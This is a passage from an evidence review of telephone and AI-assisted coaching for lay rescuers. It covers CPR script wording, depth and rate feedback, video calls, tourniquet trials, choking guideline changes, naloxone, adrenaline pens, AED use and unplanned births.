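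*CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* (Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger trial in London and two counties of Washington State. When a caller agreed to help, the dispatcher opened a sealed envelope containing one of two scripts. One script had instructions for 50 compressions in a row, and the other had instructions for two breaths and then 15 compressions, repeating. The researchers later listened to the recordings to see how far each caller got. Callers gave compressions to 80.5 percent of the patients in the compression-only group and 72.7 percent in the group with breaths. In the group with breaths, 95 of 960 callers reached the breathing step and got no further. About half of them gave no breaths, and the others gave breaths but never compressions.

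The third trial, *Compression-Only CPR or Standard CPR in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Svensson, Bohm and colleagues, 2010), took place in Sweden and included only witnessed arrests.

| Trial | Patients | Survived, compressions alone | Survived, compressions and breaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom and colleagues | 520 | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rea and colleagues | 1,941 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Svensson and colleagues | 1,276 | 8.7% | 7.0% |

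All three results favour compressions alone, but chance could explain any of them. The trials were too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), the Swedish researchers first planned for 2,213 patients in each group, enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. They cut the target to 1,000 because of a change in guidelines and practical difficulties, and their main analysis covered about 640 in each group.

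Hüpfl, Selig and Nagele (2010) pooled the trials and found survival of 14 percent with compressions alone and 12 percent with breaths, or one extra survivor for every 41 patients. The confidence interval ran from one in 20 to one in 1,250, so the benefit could be negligible. Their totals include about 700 fewer patients than the trials' main results. Those main results add up to 211 survivors among 1,839 patients (11.5 percent) with compressions alone and about 180 among 1,891 (9.5 percent) with breaths, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. Bray and colleagues did not pool the trials, citing their differences and the risk of bias.

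The increase in callers who started compressions explains only a small part of the difference in survival. If CPR saves five more people per 100 arrests, the illustrative value used earlier, then compressions for 7.8 more patients in every 100 would add about 0.4 survivors. Rea and colleagues measured a difference of 1.5. The rest may come from earlier compressions, fewer interruptions or chance.

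ILCOR now strongly recommends, on low-certainty evidence, that dispatchers teach compressions alone for adults. An adult whose heart stops suddenly was usually breathing until that moment, so the blood still carries oxygen for a while and the urgent need is to move it. Bray and colleagues add that untrained bystanders typically fail to deliver effective breaths even on a manikin, and that the public prefers compressions alone. The recommendation doesn't depend on compressions alone saving more people. If they save about as many as compressions with breaths, they are the better choice because a caller can learn them in seconds.

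Rea and colleagues tried to exclude adults whose arrest followed drowning, choking or injury, and the Swedish trial excluded these and poisoning too, according to NEJM Clinician. Among the patients in Rea's trial whose arrest turned out not to start in the heart, survival was 5.0 percent with compressions alone and 7.2 percent with breaths added. That difference favours breaths, though it could also be chance. Ambulances also arrived quickly, after 6.5 minutes on average in Rea's trial. *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown*, a review that criticises the guidelines for relying on urban evidence, gives a mean of four minutes for Hallstrom's. A coach therefore has little evidence to draw on when a caller faces a long wait, and Bray and colleagues list as an open question how long a caller should compress before the dispatcher introduces breaths.

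### Why children still get breaths

A child's heart usually stops because the child has stopped breathing properly, so by the time of the arrest the blood has lost much of its oxygen. The American Heart Association's *Part 6* (2025), the US guideline on basic life support for children, therefore keeps rescue breaths in CPR for infants and children up to puberty. The evidence comes from large observational studies, in which children did best with both chest compressions and breaths. *Dispatcher-assisted conventional cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for pediatric out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (Goto, Maeda and colleagues, 2021), one of these studies, examined 8,172 Japanese children whose bystanders had a dispatcher's help. Significantly more of the children who received breaths survived with good brain function. Bystanders who manage to give breaths may differ in other ways from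 those who don't, but the result is consistent with the cause of most children's arrests.

Rescue breaths are hard to teach by telephone. Peters and colleagues (2022), in a study described by Dainty and colleagues, had people with and without earlier training follow a dispatcher's instructions during a simulated cardiac arrest in a child. Only 17 percent of the untrained people on an ordinary telephone call managed two breaths per cycle, compared with 43 percent on a video call.

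Under the guideline, compressions alone are reasonable if the helper cannot or will not give breaths, because children who get only compressions do better than children who get no CPR. A coach should not let an argument about breaths delay compressions.

CPR instructions for adults and children can begin in much the same way, although Bowman's *Dispatchers Now Have Different CPR Instructions for Adults and Children* presents them as two scripts. The US guideline allows compressions first for children too, because in one study this delayed the first breath by less than six seconds. A lone helper gives two breaths after every 30 compressions. At the recommended rate, the first 30 take 15 to 18 seconds, and the coach can use that time to find out how old the patient is. Babies are an exception because the helper's hands go in a different position from the start, but callers usually mention that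 the patient is a baby. For babies, the guideline now recommends the heel of one hand, or both thumbs with the hands around the chest. It has dropped the old two-finger method because it did not push deep enough.

### Words that make people push harder

Guidelines recommend compressions about 5 to 6 cm deep, and older scripts gave callers that depth. Dainty and colleagues include three simulations that compared giving a depth with simply telling people to push hard.

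| Study | Instruction | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mirza, 2008 | "push down firmly 2 inches (5 cm)" | 30 mm |
| | "push as hard as you can" | 36 mm |
| Rodriguez, 2014 (child manikin) | "push approximately 2 inches" | 36 mm |
| | "push as hard as you can" | 43 mm |
| Trethewey, 2019 | "approximately 5 cm" | 35 mm |
| | "at least 5 cm" | 41 mm |
| | "hard and fast" | 47 mm |

In each study, callers pushed 6 to 11 mm deeper when they were told how hard to push instead of roughly how deep, probably because people can't measure 5 cm with the heel of a hand but can push harder. The average depth was still below 5 cm in every group. In the child study, however, only 53 percent of the people told to push as hard as they could let the chest come fully back up, compared with 75 percent of the others. The chest has to rise between compressions so that the heart can refill.

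Shorter wording also saves time in real emergencies. Leong and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,296 calls in Singapore, where dispatchers had replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". The interval from instruction to first compression was 37 seconds with the old wording, 28 seconds with the new, and 32 seconds when dispatchers used their own words.

Other changes have had mixed results:

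- A metronome fixes the pace. In Park's 2013 simulation, 32 of 33 people with a metronome kept to 100 to 120 compressions a minute, compared with 5 of 34 without one. But in the metronome group a median of 69 percent of compressions were shallower than 38 mm, against 16 percent in the other group. People who concentrate on the beat may push less hard. In a comparison of three speeds, all 24 people who heard 110 beats a minute stayed within the range, but only 7 of the 27 who heard 100 did.
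- Undressing the chest first delayed compressions by 30 seconds, from 79 to 109, and made them no better. It can wait until a defibrillator arrives and the pads need bare skin.
- Telling callers to put the phone down did not improve their compressions. Dainty and colleagues list no trial of speakerphone, which at least frees both hands without losing the coach's voice.
- Continual encouragement raised the compression rate but not the depth.

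Two of the simulations compared automated CPR instructions with a dispatcher's. Birkun and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the overall quality of CPR between people coached by a live dispatcher and people who heard a recording. The recording group started slightly sooner, after 86 seconds instead of 91. Choa and colleagues (2008) found that an animation on a mobile phone led to better hand position and pace than a dispatcher's voice did. Evidently, a machine can deliver the standard steps. But manikins don't present unexpected problems, and a recording cannot respond to a caller who reports one, such as cracking ribs.

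### A script for an overloaded mind

In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues (2026) rewrote Thailand's entire national script, based on the idea that working memory is limited and stress leaves less of it free. They cut the script from 21 steps to 16, put one action in each prompt, emphasized the key words, removed explanations and added short encouragements. They then randomly assigned 42 students without CPR training to a simulated call with either the old script or the new one.

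Recognizing the arrest took a median of 52 seconds with the new script and 74 with the old. Students rated their mental effort at 4 on a nine-point scale with the new script and 6 with the old. The first compression came after 188 seconds instead of 260, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the gain may have come from the new script leaving out the address check, which the old one kept, rather than from reducing mental load. In the Scottish calls described earlier, getting the location and contact details took a median of 36 seconds, longer than the 22-second gain in recognition. A real coach cannot skip the address unless the phone supplies it or somebody else has already taken it. A fair test would include the address check in both scripts or neither.

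The new script did not produce good compressions either. None of the 42 students reached a depth of 5 cm, and only three kept to the recommended rate. Simpler language can help people understand what to do, but it does not teach them how correct compressions feel.

ILCOR has declined to endorse any of these improvements. Bray and colleagues report that the evidence did not support even a good practice statement. Of the 31 studies that Dainty and colleagues reviewed, 16 were simulations, and many of the ideas had been examined in only one study. Such limited evidence is a good reason not to require dispatch centres to buy video systems or retrain everyone. It matters less when choosing between two phrases of similar length, since the coach has to say something. "Push as hard as you can" has better evidence than the alternative and takes no longer to say.

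### Getting a reluctant caller to start

The best evidence on persuading callers to do CPR concerns how dispatchers phrase the request. Riou and colleagues (2018) compared the phrasing in 424 Australian emergency calls. When the dispatcher asked about willingness ("do you want to do CPR?"), 43 percent of callers agreed. When the dispatcher spoke of obligation ("we need to do CPR"), 84 percent did, and when the dispatcher announced it ("we are going to do CPR"), 97 percent did. Dispatchers may have asked more tentatively when a caller already sounded reluctant, so the wording probably does not account for the whole difference. Still, announcing CPR takes no extra effort, and it fits Terri Borzillo's memory of a commanding voice.

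This finding is awkward for AI systems designed to offer choices. A polite offer such as "Would you like me to guide you through CPR?" is close to the wording that did worst. A caller can still refuse a plain instruction. A refusal may not be final, since 25 of the 66 callers who first declined agreed after the dispatcher tried again.

Many callers never reach the instruction to start compressions. In Rea's trial, where every caller had agreed to help, 14 percent of the calls never got beyond the preliminary instructions, while only 3 percent stopped between the compression instruction and the compressions themselves. Under a new protocol described by Dainty and colleagues, the main reason callers went without coaching was that the dispatcher never offered it (42 percent of such cases). In another 21 percent, the caller was not with the patient. A coach should therefore get through the preparation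 quickly and, if the caller is somewhere else, find a way to talk to someone at the patient's side.

If a rescuer is afraid of hurting the person, the coach should give a short, truthful answer, such as "You're very unlikely to hurt him, and he needs this now." Saying "You can't hurt him" is no quicker, and the King County injuries showed that it's false. If ribs crack, the coach can say that this happens and keep counting, as Lindsey Bomgren's dispatcher did.

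Some callers are physically unable to do the task. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues, 2025), six untrained people in Spain phoned the real emergency line about a manikin, and the dispatchers did not know the calls were simulated. Older callers pushed less deeply, but the three men averaged 22 years of age and the three women 60, so the effects of age and sex cannot be separated. A small or elderly caller with a heavy patient needs help, so it makes sense to ask "Who else is there?" Often there is somebody, as in the Scottish calls. A second person can help move the patient and then take turns doing compressions, so that each rescuer gets some rest. Compressions without pauses for breaths tire people sooner, and ILCOR advises watching every rescuer for fatigue.

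There is much less evidence about language barriers. Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues did not examine them, and Tippayanate and colleagues leave callers with limited language proficiency to future research. An AI coach that speaks the caller's language could have an advantage over a dispatcher who must first find an interpreter. Its developers would have to test it separately in each language, because a phrase that prompts people to act in English may sound rude or vague in another language.

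Hanging up is worse than any of these barriers because it ends the coaching. Dainty and colleagues reviewed no interventions designed to prevent it. Callers presumably hang up to open a door or ring a relative, or because they assume the call is over once they have given the address. A coach can guard against this by saying early on that the ambulance is already coming and that the caller should stay on the line. The promise to tell Katie Walker when to run for the door served the same purpose.

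### What a coach can tell from sound

On an ordinary call, the coach has the caller's voice and whatever else the microphone picks up. Counting aloud makes the most of this. In Rea's trial, dispatchers asked every caller to count the first cycle. If a caller counts n compressions in t seconds, the rate per minute is

rate = 60 × n / t

At 100 to 120 compressions a minute, 20 compressions take 10 to 12 seconds. If they take 15 seconds, the rate is 80 a minute, and the coach should count along faster to speed the caller up. Software can time this more precisely than a dispatcher who is also reading a script. It can also detect when the caller counts more slowly or sounds breathless, which suggests the caller is tiring.

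A caller may count compressions faster than they perform them, or keep counting after they stop. Sound also gives the coach almost no information about depth, hand position or whether the chest is coming back up. In the Spanish simulations, all six callers laid the patient on their back and kept their own arms straight, but only three placed their hands correctly, two reached the right depth and two kept the right pace.

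A coach that cannot observe an error can still act on how common it is. In the Thai simulation, all 42 students pushed less than 5 cm deep, so "harder" was the right correction for all of them. "Faster" was right for the 37 who were slower than 100 compressions a minute, and only two were too fast. Compressions were deeper in a simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues (2017), averaging 52 mm with a standard protocol and 58 mm with a new one. But an untrained caller is far more likely to push too gently than too hard, so a coach that doesn't know the depth should ask for harder compressions.

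Tippayanate and colleagues noticed that when the dispatcher paused, most students stopped compressing too. An AI coach may take a few seconds to work out a reply, so it can keep a count or metronome running while it prepares the next sentence. It can repeat "push hard" over the beat, because compressions in Park's trial were shallow. The coach should also give corrections while the rescuer keeps compressing, since stopping to listen to an explanation interrupts blood flow.

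### Video calls

Video lets the coach see some things that can't be heard over the phone, especially where the hands are. In the simulated child's arrest, 23 percent of untrained people had their hands in the right place with telephone guidance and 60 percent with video. Linderoth and colleagues (2021) had reviewers in Denmark judge CPR on real emergency video calls before and after the dispatcher corrected it. The share of bystanders with correct hand position rose from 56 to 72 percent, and the share with the correct rate rose from 50 to 74 percent. The share with correct depth rose only from 21 to 30 percent, and the share who let the chest come fully up did not improve. Depth is hard to judge on a phone screen, and perhaps hard to correct even when the dispatcher can see that it is wrong.

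Setting up video can delay compressions. In a 2009 simulation by Yang and colleagues, people coached by video pushed faster and deeper than those coached by voice alone (36 mm versus 25 mm), but they began 29 seconds later. For a patient who starts with a 10 percent chance of survival, that delay lowers the chance by roughly half a percentage point. Other simulations found a shorter delay or none. Starting compressions by voice and turning on the camera afterwards is therefore sensible, and a later Korean trial suggests that this order keeps most of the benefit of video. In that trial, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared an early switch to video, a later switch and no video. Mean depth was 41 mm with either switch and 36 mm with sound alone, although hand position was best after the early switch.

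Nobody has shown that adding video to a dispatcher's CPR instructions saves lives. The meta-analysis *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found survival of 22.3 percent with video and 10.7 percent with sound alone in two clinical studies. These are raw rates, and the groups may not be comparable. A dispatcher can use video only if the caller has a suitable phone and, in practice, somebody to hold it or a place to prop it up, and a patient with two helpers has an advantage even without video. Among the 1,720 Korean patients whom Lee and colleagues studied in 2020, raw survival was 14.3 percent with video and 8.9 percent without. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.20, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.94, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or with none. Six dispatchers whom Johnsen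 and colleagues interviewed after simulated video calls said that seeing the scene made their job easier but could also distract them.

### Sensors and models that watch the hands

A computer can analyze the video in place of a dispatcher. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* (de Raad, Chakroun-Walha and colleagues, 2025) reviews research up to July 2025 and includes seven studies of systems that measure compressions or give feedback on them. All seven studies involve training on manikins, and most show only that the idea can work.

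Most of these systems find the joints of the person doing CPR in each video frame and follow their movement. Pace is fairly easy to measure this way because the shoulders and wrists rise and fall with each compression. Depth is harder because the system has to convert a small movement on the screen into centimetres. SmartCPR, a Taiwanese phone app from 2024, was within half a centimetre in 84 percent of its measurements, but long hair or light from behind could hide the joints. A German system using Google's MediaPipe software underestimated deep compressions, and was tested on nine videos of one person. The newest system, by Constable and colleagues (2025), assessed posture accurately but was less reliable on depth and rate. It used footage of 53 nursing students filmed from six angles, whereas a caller has one phone and can film from only one angle at a time.

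Wearable sensors have a similar record. In a 2019 study, Di Mitri and colleagues combined a depth camera, a sensor band on the arm and an instrumented manikin. Their software recognised bent arms correctly 93 percent of the time and poor use of body weight 98 percent of the time, but it was right about depth only 72 percent of the time. Always telling an untrained caller to push harder might be right more often. Di Mitri and colleagues also warned that their system was not for beginners. A later version gave spoken corrections to ten people as they worked. Errors fell immediately after its 16 interventions, and a metronome was the most effective prompt, but overall the feedback made no significant difference. None of the seven systems used a smartwatch, which would measure movement from about the same place as the armband.

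Newer multimodal models take in live video and speech together, so in principle one model could track the caller's hands and counting while talking to them. It would have to identify which step the caller is on and whether the movement is right. The nearest work in the review is a Chinese model from 2023 that sorted the actions in 99 instructional CPR videos into 15 kinds. It was more than 91 percent accurate overall but did poorly on actions that last only a moment. Those may matter most, because a coach needs to catch a brief pause or a slipping hand. De Raad and colleagues found no results from real patients.

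For now, an AI coach can check the pace of compressions from sound alone, and a camera lets it check hand position and posture too. Neither measures depth reliably in a real room, so the coach should keep asking for deeper compressions.

### From a paragraph to spoken steps

Chatbots mostly learn to write answers for people who are reading. De Raad and colleagues describe a test of an early 2023 version of ChatGPT on 40 lay questions about cardiac arrest and CPR. Its answers were factually correct but hard to read, and reviewers rated those on CPR lower than the others. Current models write more clearly, but a well-written paragraph is still the wrong form for this task. A typical answer might look like this:

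> If the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally, they may be in cardiac arrest. Make sure the scene is safe and call emergency services immediately. Lay them on their back on a firm, flat surface and kneel beside them. Place the heel of one hand in the centre of the chest, put your other hand on top and interlock your fingers. Keep your arms straight and push down 5 to 6 cm, 100 to 120 times per minute. Let the chest rise fully after each push. If you are trained, give two rescue breaths after every 30 compressions. Continue until help arrives or an AED is available. Would you like instructions for using an AED?

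These instructions contain no errors, but their 119 words take about 48 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and the word "push" comes after 27 seconds. One sentence contains four separate demands. The instructions also give the caller two ranges of numbers to remember and end with a question that somebody doing CPR has no time to consider.

Suppose an ambulance is on its way, the patient is a man, and the caller has answered no to both questions. The coach then gives the same content one instruction at a time, moving to the next only after some sign that the last has worked.

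| The coach says | Sign that it worked | If there is no sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the phone on speaker, next to him." | The caller's voice sounds further away | Go on anyway |
| "Get him flat on his back, on the floor." | The caller says he is down | "Who else is there?" If nobody can help, start where he is |
| "Kneel beside his chest." | "OK" | Repeat it once |
| "Put the heel of one hand in the middle of his chest." | The caller can say where the hand is | "On the breastbone, between the nipples" |
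| "Put your other hand on top." | "OK" | Go on anyway |
| "Push down as hard as you can. Count out loud." | The coach hears counting | "Push now. One, two, three, four." |
| "Faster. Count with me." (only if 20 compressions take more than 12 seconds) | The count speeds up | Start a metronome at 110 |
| "Harder." | None by ear | Repeat it regularly |
| "Let his chest come right up each time." | None by ear | Repeat it now and then |

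The coach speaks 39 words before "push", which take about 16 seconds. Moving the man to the floor takes longer, but the caller spends that time acting instead of listening. The move is worth the effort because a mattress absorbs some of the force of compressions, up to 57 percent in manikin studies cited by the US guideline for children. If the man is too heavy to move, poor compressions on the bed are better than none.

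The coach leaves out what cardiac arrest is, how many centimetres to push and how to interlock fingers, because the caller does not need to know them. The coach also skips the safety check unless the caller has mentioned traffic, electricity or smoke. Once compressions are under way, the coach asks whether there is a defibrillator at the scene, as ILCOR advises. If a second person is present, the coach can send them to fetch it while the caller keeps pushing. For a child, after the first 30 compressions, the coach says "Tilt the head back and lift the chin," then tells the caller to pinch the nose and blow until the chest rises. Because the caller can see whether the chest rises, this is one of the few steps in CPR that a layperson can check without help.

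## Bleeding, choking, overdose, childbirth and care far from help

CPR is well suited to telephone coaching because the caller repeats one movement, which is the same for nearly every adult, and the coach can hear the caller counting. Tightening a tourniquet, clearing a blocked throat and delivering a baby place different demands on the caller, and far fewer researchers have studied whether telephone coaching helps with these tasks.

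In *Non-Resuscitative Telecommunicator-Assisted First Aid*, Birkun and Douma (2026) looked for every quantitative study of dispatchers guiding first aid other than CPR. They found 22, published from 2000 through 2024, fewer than the 31 that Dainty and colleagues found on improving CPR instructions alone. The first authors came from nine countries, all rich. Eight studies analysed real emergency calls, eight were simulations, five were surveys and one estimated cost-effectiveness. The 22 studies cover injuries, bleeding, choking, childbirth, opioid overdose, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), heart attack, stroke and respiratory arrest, so most of these topics have only a handful of studies. In an earlier count, *Dispatcher Telephone Assistance on First Aid*, Birkun (2022) found none on choking or childbirth.

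Some of the 22 studies found benefits, and experiments with video calls showed the technique is workable. Several also found problems, such as dispatchers straying from their scripts. It remains unclear whether the guidance changes what happens to real patients.

### What dispatchers advise after an injury

The most detailed study of real injury calls comes from northern Norway. *Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma* (Bakke, Steinvik and colleagues, 2017) compared the advice dispatchers gave in 311 calls with what ambulance crews later thought the patients had needed. Dispatchers advised 82 of the 234 necessary measures, or 35 percent. Much of the shortfall was in advice to keep patients warm, which 179 patients needed but dispatchers gave for only 54. Dispatchers advised about half of the more urgent measures (opening the airway, the recovery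 position and CPR), 28 of 55.

Callers who received advice were no more likely to give correct first aid than callers who did not. Most people in the sample helped without prompting, which weakens this as evidence against coaching. When a patient needed one of the urgent measures, all 20 callers with advice attempted it, as did 18 of the 22 without. A study this small could easily miss a real benefit. It also left out bleeding control, because the crews' forms did not distinguish minor bleeds from fatal ones.

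The Norwegian dispatchers had an index that suggested first aid for each set of symptoms, and they used it at their own discretion. Bakke and colleagues calculated that reading out everything it suggested would have covered 94 percent of the necessary measures, but also 92 percent of the unnecessary ones. That would have added about 930 superfluous instructions, or three per call. An AI coach that mentions every precaution that might apply likewise covers most of what people need but gives them too many instructions they don't need.

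### The tourniquet trial

A tourniquet is a strap tightened around an injured arm or leg to stop the blood flow. On the most common design, the Combat Application Tourniquet, the helper pulls the strap snug, twists a short rod to tighten it and locks the rod in place. Someone can bleed to death in as little as three to five minutes, according to the Stop The Bleed Coalition's *The impact of STOP THE BLEED*, so there is rarely time to wait for an ambulance crew.

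*Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons* (Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2018) tested whether instructions at the scene could replace a course, with 465 laypeople at a football stadium in Massachusetts. According to the trial's registry entry, Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Determine the Most Effective Intervention for Hemorrhage Control Readiness for Laypersons*, an assessor read out a story about an explosion, showed the participant a bleeding mannequin with a leg severed above the knee, and pointed to a box containing a tourniquet. Participants had seven minutes to apply the tourniquet, and they passed if it was in the right place and so tight that the assessor could not force a surgical clamp underneath.

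One group had no help. A second had illustrated flashcards in the box, and a third had an audio kit with buttons that played each step in English or Spanish. The fourth had first taken a 45- to 60-minute course with hands-on practice.

| Help | People | Applied the tourniquet correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 16% |
| Flashcards | 117 | 19.6% |
| Audio kit | 122 | 23% |
| Course | 122 | 88% |

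Neither aid did significantly better than no help. By a rough calculation, the effect of the audio kit was between 3 points worse and 17 points better, so it may have helped a little, but much less than the course did.

The course group had an advantage because it was tested soon after training. All the participants eventually took the course, and when the researchers retested 303 of them three to nine months later, 54.5 percent could still apply a tourniquet, more than twice the success rate of the group given an audio kit. People over 55 did worst in the retest.

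More than half of the people with cards or audio kits did not use them as intended. With a bleeding leg in front of them, they had to stop and read, or press a button before each step. The kit also explained dressings and wound packing, so its users first had to work out which instructions applied. Familiarity with an aid seems to matter. In a later simulated shooting with 325 participants, an audiovisual aid roughly doubled the odds of good tourniquet placement, and so did introducing people to the aid beforehand.

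The other likely reason is that neither aid could detect a loose strap. A tourniquet has to be tighter than most people expect, and the word "tight" doesn't convey how tight, just as "5 cm" doesn't convey how deep a compression should feel. In the course, each instructor had four trainees and could check their straps and have them twist again. During the test, nobody gave feedback. The trial therefore compared training against recorded instructions, not against coaching.

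### Better aids and live voices

Other trials found more benefit from instructions at the scene. In Goolsby, Branting and colleagues' *Just-in-Time to Save Lives*, a 2015 pilot with 194 volunteers, an instruction card raised success from 20 to 44 percent. The stadium researchers had expected a similar gain when they chose the size of their trial. *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets* (Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten trials. Success rates with the Combat Application Tourniquet were 16 to 20 percent without help, 22 to 70 percent with various aids and 88 to 92 percent after a full course. The wide range with aids suggests that the particular card, tourniquet and mannequin make a large difference.

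The best result comes from changing the tool. *The Untrained Public's Ability to Apply the Layperson Audiovisual Assist Tourniquet* (Goolsby, Jonson and colleagues, 2023) tested a tourniquet with built-in sound and visual guidance. Of 71 untrained people, 66 (93 percent) applied it correctly, compared with 16 of 73 (22 percent) who used the standard tourniquet. People using the new tourniquet were also faster, at 74 seconds instead of 126. Its mechanical design differed as well as its guidance, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Still, instructions built into the tourniquet are hard to overlook, and untrained people evidently can succeed on their first attempt.

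A live dispatcher can help with an ordinary tourniquet too. In *Protocol T*, Schultz (2026) compares the task to teaching someone to tie a shoe by telephone when they have never seen a laced shoe. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which publish the script Schultz describes, tested it in simulated calls in Salt Lake City in 2019. Of 246 volunteers, 198 (80 percent) stopped the bleeding completely. Another 32 (13 percent) took so long that the simulated patient lost more than 2.5 litres of blood and died. The test had no unguided group, and its pass mark differed from the stadium study's, so its 80 percent is not directly comparable with the stadium's 23 percent. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the same steps work much better when a person listens and answers. Speed remains a concern, as the median time to stop the bleeding was almost three minutes.

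The dispatcher must also find out what kind of tourniquet the caller has. IAED's *New Protocol T Helps Stop the Bleed* describes separate instructions for tourniquets with Velcro, tourniquets without it and makeshift ones. Even people who have taken a course may need this help, since *Effectiveness of the American College of Surgeons Bleeding Control Basic Training* (2019) found that trainees may not be prepared for designs other than the one they practised on.

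All of this assumes that somebody has recognised a life-threatening bleed. In the stadium trial a severed leg made it obvious, and Bordonaro and colleagues note that three of their ten trials listed not testing recognition as a limitation. Laypeople tend to underestimate bleeding. American students who watched videos of simulated injuries mostly rated a loss of 165 ml as moderate or milder, although the Stop the Bleed campaign teaches people to treat it as life-threatening. A coach should therefore ask whether blood is spurting, pooling on the floor or soaking through the clothes, rather than whether the bleeding is "bad", and should have the caller press hard on the wound while answering.

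### When the coach can see the wound

Video could supply some of what the audio kit lacked. In *Effects of an advanced first aid course or real-time video communication* (Hedberg, Hedberg and colleagues, 2024), Swedish construction workers and apprentices treated a simulated colleague who had fallen five metres. The colleague was bleeding heavily from a thigh artery and had an airway blocked by chewing gum. Teams of three had to press on the wound within 60 seconds or apply a tourniquet within 90 seconds, and open the airway within 90 seconds. Some teams had taken a six-hour course four to six weeks earlier, and some had a live video call with an ambulance nurse.

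| Help | Teams that controlled the bleeding | Teams that opened the airway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Course | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Video call | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Video worked very well for bleeding and much less well for the airway. A nurse can see a pulsing wound on a phone screen, and "press there" needs little explanation. To open the airway, teams had to look into the mouth and then push the jaw forward from behind its corners, a movement most people have never made. Practising on the course seems to have helped more with this than video did, although the difference could be due to chance. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only ten teams. The researchers also allocated some teams by booking date instead of at random, and the assessors knew which help each team had. With video, one team member usually had to hold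 the phone.

A connection may also fail. *Smarter faster just-in-time hemorrhage control*, a pilot with three volunteers, reports that a drone delivered a bleeding kit within reach of every simulated victim, but none of the volunteers could set up the video call. All three applied the tourniquet with voice guidance alone, and getting it tight enough was again among the hardest parts.

AI guidance for these tasks is at an earlier stage. *Development of an AI-powered AR glasses system for real-time first aid guidance* (Abo-Zahhad, Zakaria and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses that use a camera to look for bleeding, burns, fainting or a need for CPR, then show and speak the steps. The paper lists clinical trials as future work. *Smart, automated junctional tourniquets leveraging AI-driven ultrasound guidance* (Hernandez Torres, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes prototype tourniquets for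 places such as the groin, where an ordinary strap does not work. AI models read an ultrasound image, guide the user to the right spot and determine whether the tourniquet is tight enough to have stopped the blood flow. This is only a proof of concept, but a sensor that measures whether a step has worked would probably help an untrained person more than a better explanation of the step.

### Choking, and instructions that go out of date

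A person who is choking but can cough or speak is still getting air, and the coach should encourage the coughing. If the person can do neither, the helper has to force the object out. The typical mistake is to confuse these two situations, which are harder to tell apart over the telephone. If the coughing stops, the coach can't tell from the silence whether the object has come out or the airway has closed completely, and has to ask at once whether the person can speak.

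On 22 October 2025, the American Heart Association changed its US guidelines on what the helper should do next. For adults and children, it now recommends five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts, repeated until the object comes out or the person becomes unresponsive. Its previous guidelines had no choking guidance for adults and recommended only abdominal thrusts for children. Abdominal thrusts could injure a baby, so the helper instead alternates five back blows with five chest thrusts, using the heel of one hand.

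An instruction to begin with abdominal thrusts was therefore correct for an American child on 21 October and outdated the next day. A dispatch organisation can replace its script. A language model is harder to update because it was trained on decades of articles, posters and course notes, most of which predate the change and don't warn that they are obsolete. It may describe the old sequence fluently, or mix the two. Asking the model whether it is sure does not help, because most of its sources consistently give the old sequence.

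The coach should read such instructions from a short protocol, not rely on the model's memory. The protocol should have a date, a country and a named person responsible for updating it. Guidelines differ between countries, and a caller in Sydney should not get the American version merely because more text about it exists. Old advice is not always dangerous, and thrusts may well clear a child's airway, but a caller who learned the new sequence last month will lose time if the coach contradicts it.

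### Overdose, allergy, defibrillators and birth

**Opioid overdose.** Opioids suppress breathing, and the American Heart Association's signs of an overdose include slow or absent breathing, gurgling, very small pupils and blue or grey skin. The association's 2025 guidelines are its first to tell the public when to use naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect and often comes as a nasal spray. The spray does almost nothing to someone who has not taken opioids, so H in the earlier threshold formula is close to zero and a reasonable suspicion of overdose justifies giving it. The typical mistake is to give the spray and then stand back. Naloxone takes a few minutes to work, and a person who is not breathing needs CPR during that time, with breaths if the helper can give them, for the same reason that a child needs them.

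**Anaphylaxis.** An adrenaline pen injects a fixed dose into the outer thigh. It is quick to use, but people hesitate, or hold it the wrong way round and inject their own thumb. Brands differ in which end has the needle, so the coach should have the caller read the label aloud before removing the safety cap.

**Fetching and using an AED.** *Dispatcher-assisted AED use* (Snow and Whiting, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that bystanders with a dispatcher's help were generally more likely to use a defibrillator, handled it better and delivered the shock sooner. Several of the studies had a high risk of bias. *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?* describes a simulation in which 90 untrained Korean students had voice guidance, video guidance or none. The video group did best overall, especially at switching the device on and attaching the pads.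 However, according to *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres*, that group took significantly longer to deliver the shock. Since the device speaks its own instructions, a coach can mostly stay quiet and add only what the device leaves out. Talking too much is a less serious error than sending the only helper away to look for an AED, which leaves nobody to do compressions.

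**Unplanned birth.** Most births proceed without much help, so the coach's main task is to stop people from interfering. The typical mistake is pulling on the baby or, afterwards, on the cord. The helper supports the head as it emerges, dries the baby and keeps it warm against the mother's skin. A cry is the best sign a remote coach can get, and a baby that does not breathe after drying needs urgent help. For most newborns who don't need resuscitation, the American Heart Association now advises waiting at least 60 seconds before clamping the cord, up from 30. A layperson who expects an ambulance can leave the cord alone.

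### Hours of care at sea, in the air and in remote places

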